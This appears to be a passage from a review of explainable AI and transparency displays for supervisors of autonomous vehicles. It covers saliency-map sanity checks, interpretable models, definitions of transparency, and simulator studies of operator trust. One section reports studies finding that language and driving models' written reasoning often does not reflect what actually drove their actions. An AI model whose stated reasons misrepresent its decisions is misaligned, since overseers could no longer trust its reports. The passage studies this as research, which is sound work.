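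The explanation also doesn't show whether the scene lies outside the training data. Suppose the object is a generator under a tarpaulin, and no training image contained one. The classifier may still return 0.9, and the Shapley calculation will still divide the rise into 0.4 and 0.3, because the shares add up whether the label is correct or not. A program would have to compare the picture with the training data to detect an unfamiliar scene.

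Mueller and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which justify one output, from global ones, which describe how the system works in general. All the methods in this section except policy summaries are local in their basic form. An operator could study fifty heat maps and still have to infer how the system works in general.

### Fidelity and how researchers test it

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Even a clear and persuasive explanation can misdescribe the model. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a readable explanation usually cannot be faithful everywhere, so they require only local fidelity, meaning that the explanation should match the model's behaviour near the input in question. LIME can estimate local fidelity from how well the linear model fits the altered copies of that input.

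Heat maps have no such built-in check, and a plausible appearance is poor evidence that a map is faithful to the model. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, a respectable result for a network trained without information about where the objects were. But locating objects doesn't test fidelity, because if the classifier relied on tyre tracks beside a truck, a faithful map would highlight the tracks and score badly.

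In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a more direct test. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the heat map at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but those from two popular variants, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed nearly the same throughout. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training.

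In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that the network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. When they instead randomised the weights in many layers of a trained network, maps from several other methods still showed the outline of a bird. The pattern of positive and negative values in those maps was no longer related to the original, but a person judging by eye would have missed the change.

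Later work made the verdicts less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. In images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) ran the test with a simple network and artificial images, and every method it compared passed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the layer-by-layer test to an image model designed to be interpretable patch by patch, and the model's maps changed greatly. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. The test can show that a method is bad, but passing it does not establish that conclusion, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent their effect.

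Deletion tests check an explanation's ranking of the inputs by removing the highest-ranked parts and measuring how far the score falls. In the running example, removing heat lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4, while removing shape lowers it only to 0.5, which agrees with the Shapley ranking. Removing part of a picture is again difficult, because a grey rectangle among the trees may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason.

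### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that explaining black-box models is a mistake when the decisions are important. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, starts with the problem of fidelity. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the user cannot tell which ones. Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or point-scoring sheets.

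Rudin argues that for data with a modest number of meaningful variables, such as age and criminal record, interpretable models often lose a negligible amount of accuracy. For images, she points to networks that justify a label by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training examples. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe an apparent tension between performance and explainability, which they illustrate with a graph that they call notional and that contains no measurements. Despite this tension, DARPA pursued interpretable models as one of three strategies, alongside more explainable deep networks and separate models fitted to approximate a black box.

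A second objection is that people may not understand a model even if its form is simple. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can follow a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of features matter. Wachter and colleagues cite a study in which classifiers built mainly from features that people considered fair were slightly more racially biased, and less accurate, than before. Explanations from outside the model also work when somebody else has built the model and will not replace it, as is often the case for military buyers.

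Rudin's argument is strongest when people already have names for the inputs, such as water depth, slope and travel time. A route planner that weighs these could plausibly use rules that an operator can read and correct. The image classifier is a harder case because its inputs are pixels. Even with a network that compares parts of images, the operator must still judge whether a patch of shadow resembles the truck wheel displayed beside it.

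## Where researchers draw the line between transparency and explanation

A heat map over a photograph belongs to explainable AI and a route on a map belongs to agent transparency, but a written message can belong to either. Suppose the vehicle turns off the road and the operator's console displays, "Taking the riverbed because rubble blocks the bridge. Back on the road in about ten minutes." The message contains an action, a reason and a forecast. Researchers disagree about which of these count as transparency and which as explanation. The answer matters to a designer deciding what the operator should see during the mission and what can wait.

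### Live displays and backward-looking explanations

The National Academies' 2022 report divides the transparency of an AI system into two components, based on time. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, which supports situation awareness. Explainability provides the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation in retrospect, which mainly improves the operator's mental model.

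Endsley's 2019 conference talk, *Explainable and Transparent AI*, compared explainability with transparency. Endsley described explainability as "often backward looking", focused on why, and separate from the system's actions. Transparency was provided in real time, covered whatever the operator needed for situation awareness, and belonged in the operator's interface. Endsley's later article, *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), keeps this distinction but describes transparency as "current and prospective", which allows it to include forecasts.

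The argument for this line is about workload. The National Academies committee held that people cannot absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high, so decisions in fast military operations will depend mainly on the live display. Explanations would help later, by giving people a better mental model for the next mission.

The committee also named exceptions. When there is enough time, an explanation can directly influence a decision, for instance when the operator is considering a recommended course of action. A system may also explain its reasons before anyone asks, if its designers expect the question, and it can do so during the action or even before it. The committee still counted such an explanation as coming "after" the decision, because the system had already decided. People also sometimes ask for an explanation to check the explainer's reasoning, as a teacher does with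 a student.

On this definition, the action and the forecast in the riverbed message are display transparency, while the reason is an explanation that happens to arrive early. But any reason for a decision counts as coming after it, even if the operator reads it two seconds later with ten minutes of driving still ahead. The definition therefore depends on when the machine decided, although the argument for it depends on how busy the operator is. The time-based line works better for long explanations than for short ones, since five words about rubble take hardly any time to read. Endsley's own list of what operators need to understand also covers why the system is doing something, including the logic that led to the behaviour.

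### Whether reasons can wait

Christopher Miller proposes moving transparency into planning and debriefing. According to the National Academies, he argues that crews in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to review and evaluate an AI system's performance while they work. On the reconnaissance mission, a planning session might take the operator through the likely detours, including the riverbed. When the vehicle turned off the road, the operator would recognise the manoeuvre without having to read about it.

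Endsley counters that systems that learn will not stay as the crew remembers them. Developers may update such a system every day, week or month, so crews "can't just train once and be done". The National Academies add that a system may face conditions it was never trained for. On this view, people need a live display more as their mental models become less reliable.

Updates at those intervals mostly fall between missions, though, and a briefing could cover them if somebody knew what had changed. That condition is hard to meet, and the National Academies call for research into a quick way to convey how a system's behaviour and reasoning have changed, perhaps relative to what the operator already understands. Endsley's case is strongest when a system adapts during the mission or encounters a situation that nobody planned for, while Miller's is strongest for reasons that are long and stable,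 such as how the planner weighs travel time against the risk of getting stuck. Neither argument supports removing the vehicle's position and destination from the screen, since no briefing can supply them. The National Academies left for further research when to present each kind of information and whether to do so continuously, in sequence or on demand.

A possible compromise is to adjust the amount of information to the operator's condition. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, model a user's sense of control as a quantity that drifts up or down at the rate

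μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

where I is the amount of information and μ₀, β and γ are positive constants. With little information the rate is positive, and the sense of control recovers. Above a certain amount it turns negative, and a user whose sense of control falls far enough disengages. The best policy in the model is to provide information while the user has capacity to spare and withhold it when that capacity runs out.

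Margondai and Mouloua support this only with simulations of their own equations, not with human data. They also propose varying "transparency" by changing the number of features displayed or the level of algorithmic detail, which the National Academies would call explanation. Even if experiments with people confirmed the model, they would not justify hiding the vehicle's position from a tired operator.

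### Disclosing and clarifying

Another definition does not depend on timing. In *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) call a system transparent if it discloses things about itself, such as its goals, beliefs, decisions, actions or intended users. They call it explainable if it also clarifies what it has disclosed by giving causes and relations. In their search and rescue examples, a robot that announces it will search the kitchen has disclosed a decision. If it adds "because nobody did yet", it has also clarified that decision.

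Verhagen and colleagues use two more terms to describe what the user comes to know. Disclosure makes a system interpretable, meaning that users can draw their own conclusions about it. Those conclusions may vary. A firefighter told only that the robot is heading for the kitchen might suppose, for example, that it has detected something urgent there. Clarification makes the system understandable, because the user no longer has to guess how its decisions, beliefs and goals are connected.

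Under this definition, the action and the forecast in the riverbed message count as transparency and the reason counts as explanation, whenever they appear. The forecast would become partly explanation if the message added that the detour takes ten minutes because the riverbed is rough. Experimenters can easily apply the distinction by showing one group a message with its reason and another group the same message without it. In the thesis *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) keeps the distinction as the basis for later experiments and argues that what an agent should disclose or clarify depends on its autonomy and on how much the partners rely on each other.

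The weak point of the distinction between disclosing and clarifying is that it depends on wording. If the console displayed "Taking the riverbed" on one line and "Rubble blocks the bridge" on the next, each line would be a disclosure, yet almost any operator would connect them. Verhagen and colleagues would reply that making the connection takes mental effort, which an explanation saves. The effort is trivial here, but it would be greater if the second line read "Battery at 41%", and the operator might connect the two wrongly. The difference is therefore partly one of degree, and it depends on what the operator already knows.

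Their framework also conflicts with the time-based one on predictability. The National Academies treat predictability mainly as a matter for the live display. Verhagen and colleagues hold that explanations make a system predictable, since a firefighter who knows that the robot rescues children first because they are the most vulnerable can work out whom it will look for next. The riverbed message supports their view. An operator who knows about the rubble can expect a second detour if another vehicle's route crosses the same bridge. The operator could not infer this from the forecast of ten minutes, because it concerns only the first vehicle.

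### Explanations at every level of awareness

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, draw no line at all between transparency and explanation. They sort explanations by the level of situation awareness that each one supports:

| SAFE-AI level | What it covers | In the riverbed message |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | What the system did, is doing or has decided | "Taking the riverbed" |
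| 2. Comprehension | Why it did so, and what this means for its goals | "because rubble blocks the bridge" |
| 3. Projection | What it will do next or in a similar case, or what would change the outcome | "Back on the road in about ten minutes" |

In this scheme, the whole message counts as explanation, including the parts classed as transparency under the other definitions. This usage has a precedent in defence research. Sanneman and Shah adopt Gunning and Aha's definition of explainable AI, which includes conveying how a system will behave in future.

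SAFE-AI resembles the SAT model, whose Level 2 also contains an agent's reasoning. Sanneman and Shah move the agent's goals from Level 1 to Level 2, because a goal can explain an action. They also start from what a particular user needs to know, whereas they describe the SAT model as starting from the agent's attributes. SAFE-AI's levels still leave some room for interpretation, because the same statement can fit two of them. "Rubble blocks the bridge" belongs at Level 1, which includes the system's inputs, when it reports what the sensors detected, and at Level 2 when it gives the reason for the turn.

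A framework that does not separate transparency from explanation lets designers ask what the operator needs without first deciding which research tradition should supply it. Sanneman and Shah recommend testing the resulting design with an established method for measuring situation awareness, in which experimenters interrupt a task and ask people what they know.

SAFE-AI applies to classifiers as well as robots, and this breadth also carries a risk. For the object under the trees, the label "truck" is Level 1, a heat map is Level 2, and the change to the picture that would remove the label is Level 3. A contractor could supply all three and report that the console supports every level, although none of them concerns where the vehicle is going. The level numbers alone do not prevent this, but starting from the user's task, as Sanneman and Shah insist, should.

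### Explaining a model and explaining an agent

A division within explainable AI separates these cases better. Verhagen and colleagues describe data-driven explanation as an account of what a machine-learning model does with its input data. In goal-driven explanation, an agent such as a robot gives the reasons for its actions, usually to people without technical training. Some researchers call the two branches perceptual and cognitive.

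The riverbed message is entirely goal-driven. Its data-driven counterpart would be a heat map over the camera image in which a trained network detected the rubble. If the network had mistaken a shadow for rubble, the message would still accurately describe why the planner chose the riverbed, but it would be wrong about the bridge. A faithful heat map might reveal the mistake by highlighting the edge of the shadow, if the operator had time to study it.

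Distinguishing goal-driven from data-driven explanations is more useful to a supervisor than the word "explanation" alone, which could mean either. The reasons in a SAT display are mostly goal-driven, while the heat maps and Shapley values of machine learning are data-driven. The distinction works best for agents that store their goals and beliefs separately, because a program can then read the reason for an action from memory. A policy learned by trial and error has no such record. The reward decomposition described earlier only partly makes up for this, because its named estimates are themselves the output of a trained model.

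### Agents that write out their reasons

Engineers now build some robots and self-driving cars around language models that write down their reasoning before they act. These vision-language-action models take in camera images, describe the scene and what to do in text, and then output a path. Suppose such a model drives the reconnaissance vehicle and writes the riverbed message itself.

The time-based line fails first, because the model writes its reason before it produces the path. The reason is therefore neither an account of a finished decision nor a report on the vehicle's state. The same sentence both discloses and clarifies. SAFE-AI can still sort the parts of the message into levels, but the levels don't show whether the reason is true. The message has the form of a goal-driven explanation, with a belief and a plan, but a trained network generated it rather than a program reading a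 stored belief, so its fidelity is in question, as it is for heat maps.

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason, concludes that written reasoning appears to provide transparency but often does not reflect how the model reached its answer. In one line of research, reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changed the models' answers, but their logical-sounding justifications did not mention the order.

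Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four driving models. They let a model write its reasoning, changed the text, and had the same model plan a path from the changed text and the original images. In one example, an instruction to stop for a pedestrian became a statement that the way was clear and the car should keep its speed. Even a harmless change of wording can shift the output slightly, so they also paraphrased each text and calculated

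effect of meaning = (change in path after the edit) − (change in path after the paraphrase)

Changing the meaning of the written reasons moved the paths much less than blanking the cameras did. Blanking the cameras is a drastic intervention, so a much smaller effect need not be zero. But reversing the reasons should have had a larger effect if they controlled the driving. Manalu and colleagues also reran the models after erasing from the camera images objects that the models had named in their reasoning. They concluded from both experiments that the reasoning was only weakly coupled to the driving.

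*ARC* (2026), a study of robots, suggests one mechanism. It finds that the component that produces a robot's movements gives most of its attention to the images and little to the written reasoning. Attention to the reasoning rose when the researchers trained the model on texts that linked each action to its intended effect. But attention is weak evidence of influence, because a network can attend to a word without its output depending on it.

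Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language-model agents play Texas Hold'em and state their decision in a labelled line before acting. Their actions contradicted the stated decision in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, depending on the model. When a simple program inferred the decision from the free text instead, the apparent contradiction rate was 22% to 26%, mostly because the agents mentioned several options before choosing one.

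The step from reasons to decision was less reliable. In one poker hand, an agent estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the chance it needed at 16.7%. It restated a rule under which it should raise, then said it would call. Misapplied rules like this made up a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's classifiable errors, and nearly all were too cautious. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut their frequency from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Misapplied rules accounted for only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classifiable errors.

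The driving and poker results are compatible. A stated action and a performed action can agree because the same inputs produced both, even if the text had no influence on the action. Agreement is enough for an operator who wants to know what the vehicle will do next, but an operator who wants to know why it turned needs the stated reason to have influenced the choice. The same text can therefore be useful as transparency and fail as explanation. The operator can check the forecast by seeing whether the vehicle is back on the road after ten minutes, but watching it drive along the riverbed won't show whether the rubble had anything to do with the choice.

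According to earlier work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), a model's written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Du and colleagues measured how much each step of a written solution to a mathematics problem changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer. In one solution, the model wondered whether it had made a mistake in two steps that read almost alike. One step had no effect, while the other raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models used as judges could only partly identify the important steps, and an operator glancing at a console is unlikely to do better.

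Du and colleagues also found that when a small model used its "thinking" mode, which produces much longer reasoning, the correct answer was already likely from the first step in 61% of solutions, up from 24% without it. The answer was therefore often largely settled before most of the reasoning was written. If the same holds for vehicles, the reasons given for a routine detour may deserve less confidence than those for a difficult one. However, the experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so the finding may not apply to vehicles.

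In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. They compared a driving model before and after further training on 200 scenes. The training often improved the model's paths even when its written reasons stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a second model to score whether the text matched the scene, whether each step followed from the one before, and whether the path carried out the stated plan.

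Using these scores as a reward improved the consistency of the text by 4% over the best existing method of aligning reasons with actions. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistent text can still be a rationalisation, since a model may choose its path without using the text at all. Their tests on artificially altered scenes are better evidence, because they show whether reasons and actions change when the supposed cause changes. In those tests, the retrained model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading existing one.

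## Simulator experiments on transparency displays

For the past decade or so, human factors researchers have tested whether operators make better decisions when they can read an agent's reasons. They give people the same simulated mission with more or less information on the screen. Usually, a participant supervises one or more unmanned vehicles and accepts or refuses each of the agent's recommendations for them. The plainest display shows only the recommendation. Richer displays add the agent's reasons, such as "because rubble blocks the bridge", and then its predictions or its uncertainty, roughly in the order of the SAT levels.

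Some experimenters give every participant all the displays in turn. This removes differences in ability between participants from the comparison, but what people learn from one display may affect how they use the next. Others give each display to a separate group, which avoids that problem but needs many more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

### What the experimenters measure

Suppose the agent on the reconnaissance mission recommends a route 100 times and is right 80 times. Correct use is the percentage of the 80 good recommendations that the operator accepts, and correct rejection is the percentage of the 20 bad ones that the operator rejects. An operator who accepts every recommendation without checking it scores 100% on correct use and 0% on correct rejection, but can still have a respectable overall accuracy of 80%.

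Many researchers combine the two rates using signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general readiness to agree:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the rate of correct use, F is the rate at which the operator accepts bad advice (one minus the rate of correct rejection), and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the operator is better at telling good advice from bad. A negative c means the operator is biased towards agreeing.

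For example, an operator with a plain display might accept 80% of the good advice and refuse 70% of the bad, which gives a d′ of 1.37 and a c of −0.16. With a richer display, the same operator accepts 90% of the good advice and still refuses 70% of the bad, which raises d′ to 1.81 and lowers c to −0.38. A researcher could truthfully report that the richer display improved the operator's judgement, even though the operator still accepts 30% of the bad advice.

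Situation awareness needs a separate test. In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, hides the screen and asks questions called SA probes. The computer compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) asked Army pilots which warning lights were on (perception), which tasks the automation had handled in the last round (comprehension) and how many seconds remained until the next on-screen request to rate their workload (projection). The last question is less relevant to flying than the other two, because a pilot could predict what matters in the cockpit and still misjudge when the next rating request will appear.

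Experimenters usually measure workload with ratings. The NASA Task Load Index combines participants' ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration into a score from 0 to 100. It takes too long to fill in during a task, so experimenters give it afterwards, and some also ask for a quick rating from 1 to 10 during the mission. Vogl and colleagues also recorded pupil size and heart rhythm, which tend to change with mental effort.

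### Accepting good advice and refusing bad advice

Mercado and colleagues (2016) ran the experiment that later researchers cite most in favour of transparency. Participants sent unmanned vehicles on missions with the help of an agent, which recommended Plan A for each mission and offered Plan B as an alternative. To choose well, participants had to consider the vehicles' speed, sensor coverage and capabilities, the commander's intent, and incoming intelligence messages. Plan A was the wrong choice on three of every eight missions because the agent lacked information that the participant had received.

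*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the three displays. The basic one showed only a short plan, such as a sector search by a particular boat. The next added the agent's reasons in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges represented the factors behind the choice. The fullest display also marked the agent's uncertainties with see-through wedges and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

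Adding reasons raised correct use by 11 percentage points and correct rejection by 12, according to figures the National Academies quote from the paper. Adding a statement of uncertainty raised correct use by only 2 more points, to 89%, but raised correct rejection by another 14. This suggests that reasons help with both kinds of decision, while a statement of uncertainty mainly helps people reject bad recommendations. But each participant saw only three bad recommendations with each display, so a gain of 14 points is less than one extra correct rejection for every two people.

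The fullest display in this experiment counts as SAT Level 3 because it included uncertainty, although it did not predict a plan's outcome. In a similar task, Stowers and colleagues added predicted outcomes to one display and both predicted outcomes and uncertainty to another. Correct use was highest with the display that showed both, but Bhaskara notes that Stowers and colleagues did not publish the statistics needed to tell whether the difference was reliable. Participants also rated the interface as less usable when it included uncertainty.

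A group at the University of Western Australia has since run a longer series of experiments with a simpler task. Participants have about half a minute to choose between two vehicles. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and the mission assigns a weight to each score, for instance 80%, 10% and 10%. Rain and other conditions on the route change the scores. An adviser called the Recommender suggests one of the vehicles. The low-transparency display shows how the adviser weighted the three scores. The high-transparency display adds bar charts of the scores the adviser calculated, with a symbol for each condition it took into account.

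*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports one of the larger experiments with this task. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions with an adviser that was right 75% of the time. The richer display raised correct use by between half and three quarters of a standard deviation. Decisions became faster overall, and participants rated their workload slightly lower. Correct rejection of bad advice did not change. As in the worked example above, sensitivity rose and so did the bias towards agreeing.

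Two further experiments, with 73 and 88 students and an adviser that was right 80% of the time, gave weaker results. In the first, Tatasciore and colleagues found that the richer display raised correct use from 88% to 92% but did not improve sensitivity. In the second, the benefit seemed to depend on practice. The richer display made no difference to sensitivity among participants on their first block of 50 missions, but produced a moderate gain among those on their last block. This supports Lyons's warning about experiments that give novices only a brief session.

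Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled all six of the group's experiments that compared high with low transparency. On average, high transparency raised correct use and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered perceived workload and increased trust. It did not raise correct rejection, and it made people more inclined to agree with the automation. Publication bias is unlikely to explain the gains, since the pool includes the group's disappointing results.

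Bad advice most likely still got through because people did not check the charts closely. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft and colleagues (2023) observed checking directly. Their participants could verify the adviser's recommendation with a calculator, but each use cost them money. Those with the more transparent display used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. When the financial stakes of a decision were higher, participants verified more of the advice and refused more of the bad recommendations, but they also reported a higher workload.

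In this experiment, higher stakes improved correct rejection more than showing participants more information did. The effect of stakes is not firmly established, however. Tatasciore and colleagues varied the stakes in the same way with 73 students and found no effect on accuracy or on how often participants asked for the fuller display when they had the choice.

The effect of a transparency display also depends on how reliable the adviser is. Gegoff and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, told participants before each block of missions how reliable the adviser was. The richer display helped people refuse bad advice only when reliability was low. This may explain why Mercado and colleagues found a gain in correct rejection where the Australian experiments mostly did not. Mercado's agent was wrong on more than a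 third of missions, so participants had good reason to read its arguments. If so, transparency may not help people catch the errors of the nearly always correct agents that military buyers would want. Bainbridge had already pointed out that people are poor at watching for rare failures.

A more direct way to prompt checking is to have the adviser state its confidence. The 2024 experiment with 131 students did this for half of them. "Highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60%. When the adviser was only somewhat confident, participants refused more bad advice, but they also refused more good advice and took longer to decide. The gains and losses cancelled out, and the labels worked no better with the richer display. Confidence labels had seemed more useful in earlier work by McGuirl and Sarter, who gave pilots advice about ice forming on their aircraft.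 But low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by doing the opposite.

### When more information made things worse

RoboLeader is a software agent that the US Army Research Laboratory developed to manage a group of robots for one human supervisor. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that used RoboLeader to study complacency, the tendency to accept a system's advice without examining it. Participants led a convoy of three vehicles, one crewed and two uncrewed, through a simulated town. RoboLeader sometimes recommended a detour, and its advice was sometimes wrong. Participants also had to answer radio messages and watch for threats, which left less attention for the route.

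One group saw only a recommendation to change route. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third group saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report in hours. In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but none about the alternative. Seeing the reason made participants less complacent, which mostly meant they accepted fewer wrong recommendations. Adding the age of the report made them more complacent again, and their trust matched the agent's performance less well.

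It makes sense to display the age of a report, and an operator on the reconnaissance mission would surely want to know that the map of the far bank is old. But fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened, and participants could not tell which from the message. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity led people to fall back on the agent's recommendation. If they are right, the problem with the longest message was that it raised a question participants could not answer, and its few extra words hardly mattered.

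In the second experiment, participants also received information about the alternative route. The agent's reasons now had little effect on complacency, presumably because participants could compare the routes themselves. Showing the age of the report still appeared to do harm, since participants who saw it performed worse and decided faster. Individual differences also mattered more than in the first experiment. The value of an agent's reasons therefore depends on what else the operator can see.

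In another experiment by Wright's group, participants chose routes that would get a squad of foot soldiers to its destination using the fewest resources. The fullest display added a graph of how each choice would affect resource use over the whole mission. Bhaskara also lists this study among those in which additional information lowered performance. None of the five early experiments in that 2017 review showed an effect of transparency on workload ratings, even where the extra information did not improve performance.

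### What operators know

The Australian group's 2024 experiment did not measure situation awareness, and better decisions about advice do not prove that it improved. The Army's studies of the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad, did measure situation awareness. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues divided 45 students into three groups of 15. Participants watched an icon of the robot move across a map and answered probes at intervals, but could not redirect the robot. One group saw only the robot's current condition, such as its battery level. A second group also saw zones that might help or hinder it, coloured green or red. A third saw the zones, the robot's expected condition at the end of the route, and markings for uncertain information.

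Each participant answered every probe 18 times. These are the average scores on four of the eight probes:

| Probe | Condition only | With zones | With zones, forecast and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green now? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources fell most recently? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| What type of hazard did the robot last pass through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why did the resources fall? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

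The first group's display did not show the hazards, so those participants could not have known the answers to the probes in the last two rows, where transparency appears to help greatly. Boyce and colleagues judged the comparison unfair and left such probes out of their main analysis. On the questions that everyone could answer, the three groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. An overall statistical test across the probes was significant, but no pairwise comparison was. The two groups that saw the zones did not differ reliably on any measure of awareness.

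The choice of probe questions is a problem for the whole method. If the questions cover information that only the richer display contains, people using that display will score higher, but the result shows little more than that they can read it. Questions limited to information on every display don't measure the benefit that the extra information was meant to provide. A fairer test would ask something that matters to the mission and that people could work out from any of the displays, though more easily from some than others, such as whether the robot will need a new battery before it gets back.

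Trust rose over the session only in the group that saw the zones without the forecast and uncertainty, so it did not increase with the amount of information either. In a later experiment with the same robot, Selkowitz and colleagues found that awareness was better when the display showed the agent's reasons and predicted outcomes, but the advantage disappeared when they added uncertainty. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, however, uncertainty brought the largest gain in correct rejection. Together, the results suggest that the value of showing uncertainty depends on the task. It is useful to someone who must accept or refuse a plan, but may only clutter the screen for someone who is watching.

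Vogl and colleagues tested 24 Army pilots, who had an average of about 2,600 flying hours. The pilots performed four tasks at once: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. Software estimated their workload and could take over a task when the estimate crossed a threshold. A panel showed the estimate and the thresholds in only half of the runs. The researchers also varied whether the software took over a task by itself or only suggested that the pilot hand it over.

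Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced both comprehension and projection, and they recommend hiding it by default during demanding flying. Their reported averages support only part of this. Comprehension fell with the panel, from about 0.78 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, but projection more than doubled, from about 0.29 to 0.63. Pilots rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 with or without the panel, and their scores for efficient multitasking were higher with it. Some of the statistical tests combined many measures into one, which can obscure the direction of an effect. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for hiding the panel. It also did not test the effect of information alone, because the panel gave pilots some influence over how the software made its decisions.

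Who controlled the handover had a larger effect on comprehension. Pilots who decided when to hand over averaged about 0.84, against 0.64 when the software took over unasked. Some of this gap may come from the probes, since a pilot who has just made the handover should easily recall which tasks were automated. Even so, that memory helps a pilot who needs to know who is flying the aircraft, and it required no extra panel.

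### Licensed crews and navigators

Most of the evidence so far comes from students who learned an artificial task in about an hour. *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three studies of licensed nuclear-plant crews in simulators that reproduce a full control room. The first two studies covered fairly traditional automation, such as the controllers and protective interlocks on individual pieces of equipment. Displays that made this automation's activity visible generally improved the crews' performance.

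The third study tested a more agent-like system that worked at the level of the plant's procedures, and the benefit did not clearly carry over. A valve controller has one purpose and a few possible states, so a symbol beside the valve can show nearly everything an operator needs. An agent that works through a procedure has goals, intermediate steps and reasons for each step, and which of these a crew should see is less obvious. This makes the results harder to apply to unmanned vehicles, because their route planners resemble the agent in the third study more than the valve controllers in the first two.

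Van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) tested 34 navigators with a system that steers ships to avoid collisions, varying how much the system disclosed and how complex the traffic was. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists this study with the nuclear-plant studies as evidence that transparency also helps experts in realistic tasks, while Vogl and colleagues cite it to support a warning that another panel gives people more to scan and adds to their mental workload. The same display could have both effects, and a navigator on a quiet bridge might accept extra workload that a helicopter pilot could not.

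Designers can also provide transparency before the task begins. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified collision-avoidance task with an imperfect decision aid. In one experiment, the instructions told some participants which features of the situation the aid based its recommendations on. These participants followed the aid more often and performed better. This supports Lyons and Miller's view that training can partly replace a display. But following the aid more often improves performance mainly when the aid is usually right, so the finding resembles the Australian gains in correct use and does not show that participants became better at spotting errors.

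### Why the pooled results disagree

Reviewers have reached different conclusions about these experiments. Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, examined 17 experiments and found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, without added workload. A meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) was also favourable. In an earlier review of 15 studies, cited by the National Academies, Wickens and colleagues found that transparency helped with the out-of-the-loop problem. Rajabiyazdi, however, could not conclude from a meta-analysis of ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average.

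The reviewers disagree partly because they counted different outcomes. A typical experiment measures correct use, correct rejection, decision time, awareness, workload and trust. A narrative review can fairly describe an experiment as favourable if several of these improved and none got worse. A meta-analysis of task performance has to reduce each experiment to one comparable number, and gains in trust or awareness do not count towards it. The choice of measure can change the conclusion, as in the six Australian experiments, where transparency clearly improved correct use but had no detectable effect on correct rejection.

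The variety of the experiments probably matters even more. A meta-analyst who assumes that the true effect differs from one study to another calculates the uncertainty of the average roughly as

standard error = √[(τ² + s²) / k]

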